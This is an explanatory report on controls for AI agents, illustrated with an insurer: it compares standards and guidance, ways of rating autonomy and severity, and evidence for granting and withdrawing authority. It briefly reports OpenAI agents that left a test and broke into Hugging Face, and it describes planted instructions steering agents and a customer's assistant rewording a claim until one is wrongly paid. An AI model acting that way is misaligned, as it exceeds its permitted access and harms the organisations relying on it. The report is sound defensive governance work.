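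In the outline, NIST's staff match known attacks on AI systems to controls in the catalogue, identify which of these an organisation with moderate-level security should already have, and adapt the controls to each use case. Least privilege, for example, is already a moderate-level control, but the outline adds advice on applying it to predictive AI. The candidate controls for predictive AI include event logging, review of audit records, control of configuration changes, isolation of processes and fail-safe procedures. Because the method starts from attacks, an overlay would probably help the insurer more against text planted in an invoice than against the misread email in claim F-2207, which involved no attacker.

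Outside the overlays, NIST published design tenets for AI agents on 27 October, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). The tenets call for the separate identities, limited and revocable access, and tamper-evident records described in earlier sections. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise its incident-response guidance, and that its work on monitoring could lead to updates to its log-management guidance.

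### Frameworks, certificates and joint guidance

Singapore's framework for agents, written by IMDA, is guidance and carries no penalties. The digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) announced it in January and called it a living document. The 20 May update, version 1.5, added advice on multi-agent systems and change management, and separated the responsibilities of companies that supply agent platforms from those of companies that build systems on them (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

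ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation, including policies, responsibilities and risk assessment. Outside auditors can certify compliance. The organisation selects its own controls and justifies the ones it omits. A certificate is therefore evidence of a documented process, but not that a specific control works, such as the stop button on an insurer's payment agent.

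AIUC-1 addresses that question more directly, because it is a standard for agents and includes tests of the agent itself. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also works on insurance for agents, which gives it a commercial interest in the standard's adoption. It also has a reason to make the tests hard, since a certified agent that fails may lead to an insurance claim.

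National cyber agencies have published two sets of joint guidance on agents, both voluntary. The guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its international partners, described earlier, concentrates on privileges and identity. On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten practices for incidents during training and testing. Singapore's framework and the Australian-led guidance preceded the US practices, although the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) calls them the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of agents. The US practices mainly address organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, though deployers can use them too.

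They define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by one or more agents that compromises the operator's limits or its means of oversight. An action that follows an attacker's planted text counts as instructed, so if the payment agent sent money to an account named in a doctored invoice, the insurer would have an ordinary security incident. The OpenAI agents that left their test and broke into Hugging Face seem to fit the definition, since nobody had told them to. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should check before a restart that monitors, logging, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work.

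The table compares what each document asks for. The entries for NIST's overlays come from the predictive outline and may change.

| Document | Force | Logs | Override | Coordination between agents | Lifecycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic, kept at least six months | People can reverse output and stop the system | Resilience to errors from interaction with other systems | Risk management and monitoring throughout use |
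| NIST overlays | Voluntary, none published | Event logging, review of records | Fail-safe procedures | Left to the last volume | Training, deployment and maintenance |
| Singapore's framework, 1.5 | Voluntary | A core component of an agent | Approval at significant checkpoints, tracking of override rates | Advice on multi-agent risks | Testing and change management |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, open to certification | Event logs, at least while the system is in use | Reviewers with authority to override, as guidance | Division of responsibilities with suppliers and customers | Controls from design to operation |
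| AIUC-1 | Voluntary, open to certification | The agent's actions and outputs | Alerts that send risky outputs to a person | Limits on tool calls | Repeated outside testing |
| Australian-led guidance | Voluntary | Records tied to each agent's identity | Withdrawal of access | Strict limits on privileges | Management of identities |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary | Check that logging works before a restart | Shutdown policies, means to block or end activity | Limits on network access, traps that reveal agents out of bounds | Risk assessment before start, outside audits |

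The coordination column is the weakest. Three of its seven entries limit what an agent can access, and few of the others cover what one agent tells another. None of the documents requires a source for the word "confirmed", a check that would have stopped claim F-2207.

Voluntary documents can have indirect legal effects. The insurer could make keeping traces for two years a condition of the repair firm's contract, and the firm would then owe that duty to the insurer. In the EU, a provider that follows an officially recognised harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't by itself create that presumption.

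### Does existing law fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act fits agents badly because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is distinct. To illustrate how unevenly agents perform, they describe Anthropic's experiments in which its model Claude ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. A provider's tests before release may therefore reveal little about how an agent will perform elsewhere.

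They also argue that the Act's accuracy requirement for high-risk systems, in Article 15, presupposes a right answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single allocation is correct. They find Article 14's oversight requirements similarly ill-suited to systems that people want to run with little human involvement. Responsibility is also divided between the model's developer, who can't foresee which tools a customer will connect, and the customer, who knows little about the model.

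One reply is that these duties already cover agents because lawmakers wrote them to be technology-neutral. The Act's definition of an AI system includes "varying levels of autonomy" and adaptation after deployment, and Article 14 requires more oversight as autonomy rises. Article 15 requires resilience to errors that arise from interaction with other systems. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that most agents are AI systems under the Act. They also note that the EU's voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models calls for testing models with tools attached and lists collusion between AI systems as a source of risk.

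The EU AI Act doesn't class AI agents that handle home insurance claims as high-risk, but laws that never mention agents still limit them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to most insurers since January 2025, requires them to limit access to their systems to approved functions, test and approve changes, and record incidents. These duties apply whether a clerk, a script or an agent has the access. Under EU data protection law, a customer whose claim an agent refuses with no person involved can generally insist that a person reconsider it, if the refusal affects them significantly.

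The reply is convincing on whether the law reaches agents, and for a single agent inside one company, existing duties on access, changes and records match most of the controls in the earlier sections. It is weaker on interaction between agents. The Act attaches its duties to "the system", and it's often unclear whether three cooperating agents are one system or three. This can determine whether a fraud agent in a health-pricing pipeline is high-risk. When the insurer's assessment agent relies on a report from the repair firm's agent, each company may keep its own part of the record, but Articles 12 and 26 don't require either to combine the parts. The insurer can get the repair firm to agree to that by contract, but it has no contract with the maker of a customer's personal assistant.

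## How organisations match controls to systems

The EU AI Act sorts systems by their use, so the insurer's home claims agents avoid its strictest duties however much money they move. NIST plans to sort systems by architecture but has published no overlays yet. The insurer therefore has to decide itself which controls each system needs. Applying every control to every system would waste effort and could do harm, because a handler who spends her day approving harmless file lookups has less attention left to catch a bad payment.

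An organisation can sort its systems by architecture, autonomy, the severity and reversibility of their actions, or who governs the other agents they interact with.

### Architecture

The insurer's three stages are based on system architecture, going from a system that only produces text to a single agent and then to several agents. This order shows which controls apply at each stage, because a system without tools makes no tool calls to log and a single agent has no handoffs to check. The insurer can also see what to prepare. For example, each agent needs its own identity before anyone can trace a claim through three agents.

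The number of agents is a much weaker guide to the harm they can do. Suppose the insurer has five research agents that read storm reports, building costs and old claims, and write a weekly summary for the pricing team. It also has one maintenance agent that can edit all 80,000 home policies. If a research agent misreads a repair estimate and the other four repeat the error, the pricing team gets a bad summary, which it can check before changing a price. The maintenance agent might receive the instruction "raise the excess to $100 for holiday homes" and apply it to every policy. Staff would have to correct the affected records and find every claim the insurer had settled on the wrong terms.

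An organisation that chose controls by architecture alone would put the stronger ones on the research agents, although the maintenance agent is much more dangerous. This comparison depends on the research agents being unable to send data out. If they could read medical reports and open any web page, planted text might lead one of them to leak a report.

Stability Solutions, which builds systems for verifying data, reached a similar judgement, according to one of IMDA's case studies. The company runs 26 agents internally and gives them as much company information as possible. It considered a single agent, Howard, riskier because Howard answers questions from outsiders who might try to manipulate it. Howard therefore works from its own restricted dataset, and employees vet outsiders' messages before Howard receives them.

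Adding agents can reduce risk. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal assistant agents, is to use several agents with narrow roles instead of a single "all-powerful" one. Organisations that do this need new controls on handoffs between agents, but a failure in any one agent can do less damage.

### Severity and reversibility

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating business processes, sorts actions instead of systems. It replaced its own ServiceNow system for IT requests with an agent built on its product, Hero. Before the launch, it scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the request types into three tiers.

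| Tier | Share of tickets | Typical requests | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Resolve the request without an engineer |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
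| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Changes to live software, security settings and permissions | Nothing |

In tier 1, the agent proposes a solution, the employee who made the request confirms it or objects, and the agent adjusts until it can close the ticket. The agent records how it classified the request and how confident it was, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of these records biweekly. In tier 2, the agent checks logs, queries the connected systems and writes a summary of the probable cause. Dayos says it will reconsider some tier 3 actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection are proven in live use.

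Dayos sells the product described in this account, which it supplied for a framework that invites companies to submit their experiences. It reports that the replacement took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence costs. It doesn't report how many tickets the agent handled wrongly or what the audits found.

The tiers would have caught the maintenance agent at once, because a bulk change to live policies is severe and hard to reverse. But a rating can be wrong. A password reset looks fully reversible because an engineer can reset the password again. If an impostor requested it, however, he will confirm that the agent solved his problem, and a second reset won't undo his access to the employee's mail in the meantime. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes reversibility depend on what a tool does and what a rollback requires in practice, regardless of who authorised the action.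 The insurer should therefore ask whether an undo command exists and what a mistaken action could lead to before anyone discovers it.

The agent can also put individual tickets in the wrong tier. An "access request" belongs in tier 1 and a "permission modification" in tier 3, but an employee could describe the same change either way. If the agent treats a tier 3 request as tier 1, it acts alone on a change it isn't allowed to make. Credentials that can't change permissions would contain this mistake.

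Rating actions one at a time also misses totals. A payment of $180 is minor, but an hour of wrong ones may not be.

### Autonomy

Scales of automation are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out a widely used scale for agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and each of its five levels corresponds to a different role for the user.

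A hypothetical example shows that autonomy is a design choice. At every level of autonomy, a user asks the same agent, with the same model and tools, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports when the user asks | The whole plan and every decision |
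| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then shares the work with the user | Edits the plan, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's views on sources and direction | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a login, a decision on a consequential action or help with a failure | Approves or rejects what the agent refers |
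| 5 | Observer | Produces the full report, working around any obstacle | Can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

IMDA, which refers readers to this work, uses only four levels and has no equivalent of the consultant.

The levels show how much safety depends on a person, and therefore which controls need the most attention. At level 4, the insurer has to worry about handlers who approve without reading. At level 5, there are no approvals, so the insurer has to rely on monitoring, caps and the off-switch.

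The levels don't measure the range of actions an agent can take, which Feng and colleagues call its agency and treat separately. The insurer's maintenance agent would be at level 4 if an employee approved each batch of changes, but its mistakes would still affect 80,000 policies.

A lower level isn't always much safer. Feng and colleagues consider a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself about as risky as a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval from a user to do so.

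Feng and colleagues count an agent as a user if it makes the original request, so the insurer's assessment agent is a user of its payment agent. If the payment agent needed the assessment agent's confirmation before each payment, it could qualify as level 4 even though no person was involved. The insurer should therefore record which person or agent is the approver alongside the level.

### Who governs the other agents

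None of these approaches accounts for whose agents the insurer's own agents deal with. Reid and colleagues sort systems on this basis into three tiers, which were applied to the insurer in the section on handing over work. The tiers are singular governance within one organisation, federated governance under shared rules, and open environments with no common authority. An organisation moves between tiers by changing where it deploys its agents, whatever they are capable of. Buying an agent from a supplier doesn't change the tier by itself, because Reid and colleagues treat the organisation and its supplier as jointly deploying one agent.

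However, a customer can change the tier without asking. Suppose the insurer has a single chat agent that settles food claims of up to $100. The insurer tested it with people, and on average it wrongly accepts one in 200 descriptions of a loss that the policy doesn't cover. A customer whose claim it refuses might reword the description twice and then give up. Her personal AI assistant, told to get the claim paid, could reword it 200 times overnight.

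chance of a wrong payment = 1 − 0.995ⁿ, where n is the number of attempts

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 1.5% with three attempts and about 63% with 200. This assumes the attempts are independent, so the true figure may be lower if the chat agent tends to refuse every version of the same story. The insurer's architecture diagram still shows one agent, and its tests with people would not have revealed this risk.

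The insurer can fix this without detecting the assistant by sending any claim to a handler after the third description, which also limits a persistent person. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may wrongly place a service under singular governance because they expect its users to be people, so the insurer should assume that customers' agents will use any service open to customers.

The governance tiers can also miss how much damage an agent could do. The maintenance agent works only with the insurer's own systems, so it belongs to the tier with the fewest additional risks, although it could do more damage than the chat agent.

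| Way of sorting | What it shows best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Which controls have something to act on | The size of the harm, and agents that outsiders bring |
| Severity and reversibility | Where a single mistake is most costly | Many small actions that add up, and effects that spread before anyone notices |
| Autonomy | How far safety depends on somebody's attention | What the agent can do, and whether its user is a person |
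| Governance of other agents | Where the organisation's own controls stop working | Serious harm inside its own systems |

### The insurer's control table

The insurer can use all four. It first lists the actions each system can take and rates them for severity and reversibility, which rules some out. It then chooses a level of autonomy for each remaining action and considers who the system might be dealing with. Finally, it uses the system's architecture to list the controls it can choose from.

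The table applies this to home claims. "New" marks a control that appears for the first time, and "tightened" marks one that the insurer makes stricter or more detailed than at the previous stage.

| Control | Drafting assistant | One payment agent | Triage, assessment and payment agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | New: letters and summaries, no decisions on cover | Tightened: staff may not lend it their logins | Unchanged |
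| Input and output filters | New: block account numbers and promises of payment | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Access to data | New: only files that the handler may open | Tightened: only the records a payment needs | Tightened: each agent gets the fields for its own step |
| Identity | New: logged as acting for a named handler | Tightened: its own identity and short-lived credentials | Tightened: a separate identity for each running copy |
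| Permission to act | None, as it has no tools for action | New: approved claims up to $500, into the account on file | Tightened: only the payment agent can move money |
| Spending cap | None | New: $5,000 an hour | Tightened: one balance shared by all copies |
| Human review | New: a handler reads every letter | Loosened: a handler sees only second payments on a claim | Tightened: also claims with no evidence for the cause |
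| Logs | New: prompt, documents, output, model version, user | Tightened: every call, its authority and its result | Tightened: a shared task identifier and every handoff |
| Stopping | None beyond switching it off | New: revoke credentials, then end the process | Tightened: signal every agent, and block calls by task |
| Undoing | None, as the handler corrects the draft | New: a delay before payments leave, and restorable records | Tightened: a search for later steps that relied on the error |
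| Handoff checks | None | None | New: required fields, with a source for the cause of loss |
| Group monitoring | None | None | New: a map of links, alerts, a limit on running copies |
| Testing | New: sample letters, repeated when the model changes | Tightened: attempts at forbidden payments | Tightened: all agents together, with deliberate faults |
| Registry entry | New: owner and model version | Tightened: purpose, permissions, review date | Tightened: which agents exchange work |

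Human review is the only control that loosens. The handler no longer reads the system's output before it takes effect, so the four new controls in the same column (permissions, a cap, a way to stop the agent and a way to undo payments) have to replace that review.

In the last column, ten of the fourteen controls become stricter and only two are new. An insurer whose single agent has vague permissions and patchy logs can't make up for them by buying software that monitors groups of agents, because that software would depend on the same logs.

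The other ways of sorting systems then change individual cells. The maintenance agent is a single agent, but its edits should wait for approval when they affect more than, say, 50 policies. The chat agent needs a limit on attempts and a rule to treat customers' messages as unverified, whether a person or a program wrote them. The five research agents need a shared task identifier but no spending cap. If the drafting assistant can open medical reports, its access to data may need stricter limits than the payment agent's.

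IMDA lists further factors that could change a cell, including how well the business tolerates errors, whether the agent stores sensitive data between sessions, and how much an outside supplier lets its customer see. Reid and colleagues add that an organisation may reasonably accept fewer controls and a higher failure rate where the potential harm is minor. For example, the insurer can accept an occasional awkward phrase from the drafting assistant.

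### Evidence for giving and withdrawing authority

The table describes an agent at launch. The insurer will eventually want to let an agent do more, and it needs to decide what evidence would justify that.

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates". An outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company, would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an argument, with evidence, that it behaves at that level and no higher. The outside body would then run private tests. The certificate would cover only one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. Adding a tool that can change a database, for instance, could invalidate it, although a minor change might need only a quick review.

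They also sketch a way to find an agent's level, which they call an assisted evaluation. The insurer could run it on its payment agent as follows:

1. It sets a pass mark, such as 98% of test claims handled correctly, and lets the agent work alone. An agent that reaches the mark would count as level 5. This one gets 94%.
2. It repeats the test with a handler who only approves or rejects what the agent refers to her. The score rises to 98.5%, so the agent counts as level 4.
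3. If the score had stayed below 98%, the handler would have given advice in the next round and shared the work in the one after.

Starting at the level the insurer expects would save some rounds. Unlike an ordinary benchmark of solo performance, the method measures how much help an agent needs. But a pass mark counts all failures equally. A mark of 98.5% allows 15 wrong results in every 1,000, whether they are payments that are $5 short or payments to strangers. An agent that passes alone on easy claims would also count as level 5, however it might perform on difficult ones.

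The insurer can avoid the first of these problems by starting from the loss it will accept. Suppose the payment agent would make 1,000 payments a month without review, averaging $180 each, and the insurer will accept up to $900 a month in wrong payments.

tolerable error rate = 900 ÷ (1,000 × 180) = 0.5%

By the approximation used earlier for error-free trials, the insurer needs about 600 consecutive error-free payments (3 ÷ 0.005) before it can be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 0.5%. The same calculation shows why people should keep control of some actions. If a mistaken bulk change by the maintenance agent would cost $400,000 to fix, and the insurer will accept an average loss of $40 per change, the error rate has to be below 1 in 10,000. Confirming that would take about 30,000 error-free changes, more than the insurer would make in decades. A person should approve each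 bulk change, or the agent should lose the ability to make them.

A clean record is evidence only if somebody looked for errors, so the insurer should have an experienced assessor re-examine a sample and check that reviewers catch planted errors. It should also test the controls that will replace the handler by rehearsing a stop and trying to exceed the cap. Evidence about one action is little evidence about another, so a perfect record of paying food claims does not show that an agent can refuse them correctly.

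Withdrawing authority should take far less evidence than granting it. The insurer should pause an agent after one attempt to act outside its permissions, even if the policy engine blocked the attempt and no money moved. It should also return an agent to its earlier limits when the model, tools or type of claim changes, until the agent passes its tests again. If a supporting control fails, for example because the log stops recording or no handler is on duty, the agent should lose whatever authority depended on that control.

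A rising error rate is harder to judge because some variation is due to chance. At a true rate of 0.5%, the insurer would average five wrong payments a month.

| Insurer lowers the limit at | Chance of a false alarm in a normal month | Chance of reacting in the first month if the error rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 11 wrong payments | 1.4% | 42% |
| 9 wrong payments | 7% | 67% |

The lower trigger seems better here because a false alarm makes handlers check more payments for a week, whereas a missed alarm leads to another month of doubled losses. For an agent that books emergency hotel rooms, a false alarm would leave families waiting, so the insurer might prefer the higher trigger.

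Any supervisor on duty should be able to lower a limit immediately, but raising it again should follow the same approval process as any other increase.

### What organisations do in practice

The large AI companies also widen agents' authority in steps, but in different ways. As earlier sections described, OpenAI limited which employees could use its long-running model, Anthropic's auto mode changes who reviews an action, and Microsoft's agent identities start with limited permissions.

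Google and three Singapore public bodies tested agents that operate a computer before relying on them for public services. According to IMDA, one of the three, the jobs were checking government websites for faults, testing the safety of chatbots and helping citizens apply for social assistance. In the social assistance applications, the agent often included unnecessary personal details. In the chatbot tests, planted instructions sometimes led it to open arbitrary web addresses. People reviewed the agents' work throughout, and some of the chatbots ran in a test environment.

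These companies change in stages who uses a system, who reviews its work, what it is permitted to do and where it is used. None of them uses the number of agents as a starting point for choosing controls. The evidence is limited because the accounts come from the companies or their partners.

Two of IMDA's other case studies combine several ways of sorting systems. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, rates its agents on five levels that take into account their permissions, data and extent of human oversight. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the top get a further design review and, where appropriate, testing. MSD is building software that enforces rules while agents run, and won't enable its highest levels of autonomy until the software is in place. It also confines agents that come with suppliers' products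 to those products, since no supplier has tested every combination with other companies' systems. OCBC, a Singapore bank, allows less autonomy for the agents that draft reports on how private clients acquired their wealth. These agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and a person makes every decision.

Reid and colleagues found two main patterns in their mid-2026 consultations. Inside organisations, agents have a fairly broad scope, but a person or a program can check what they produce, as with code and research. Agents that deal with customers have strict safeguards and narrow tasks, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering questions from an approved handbook. In both cases organisations seem to be trading scope against risk. Organisations seldom connect agents on purpose, so for most of them the last column of the insurer's table is for future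 planning.

Unplanned connections are more pressing. Employees' assistants already interact through shared calendars and documents, and consumers have begun to use general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes to access companies' services. Reid and colleagues point out that consumers can approve these agents themselves, with no risk department to slow them down.

The products differ widely in autonomy. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the five levels to 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*.

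| Type of agent | Levels of autonomy |
|---|---|
| Chat agents | 1–3 |
| Browser agents | 4–5 |
| Enterprise agents, while a customer designs them | 1–2 |
| Enterprise agents, once deployed | 3–5 |

The enterprise agents pose a particular problem for an organisation that classifies an agent only once. An employee controls every decision while she builds an agent step by step, but the finished agent may then run without her. The insurer should therefore rate the agent on how it will run once it is finished.

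The AI Agent Index relies on public information and correspondence with developers. It reports that 23% of the companies had replied by publication and that developers made substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Kevin Feng, the lead author of the autonomy levels, also co-wrote the index, so its ratings aren't an independent test of whether other people would apply the levels the same way.

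Use of agents is growing fastest in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), questioned 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June. Among those at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among those at smaller organisations, the figure stayed at about 22%.

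The shares are much lower within any one function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* puts them at 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Chatbots remain more common, and 47% of respondents told Tinkoff and colleagues that their organisations were scaling them across the enterprise. Many organisations therefore still need the first column of the insurer's table at least as much as the second.

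These are respondents' own descriptions, and McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI. "Scaling" does not indicate how much an agent may do or whether it works with other agents, so the growth is compatible with what Reid and colleagues found. A company could use thousands of coding assistants without deliberately connecting any of them.

Buyers may struggle to rate agents. The AI Agent Index found that developers publish far more about their products' features than about safety. If the insurer wanted to buy a browser agent, the supplier's website would probably list the tasks the agent performs, but the insurer might have to ask for test results, or run the tests itself, to fill in the table.
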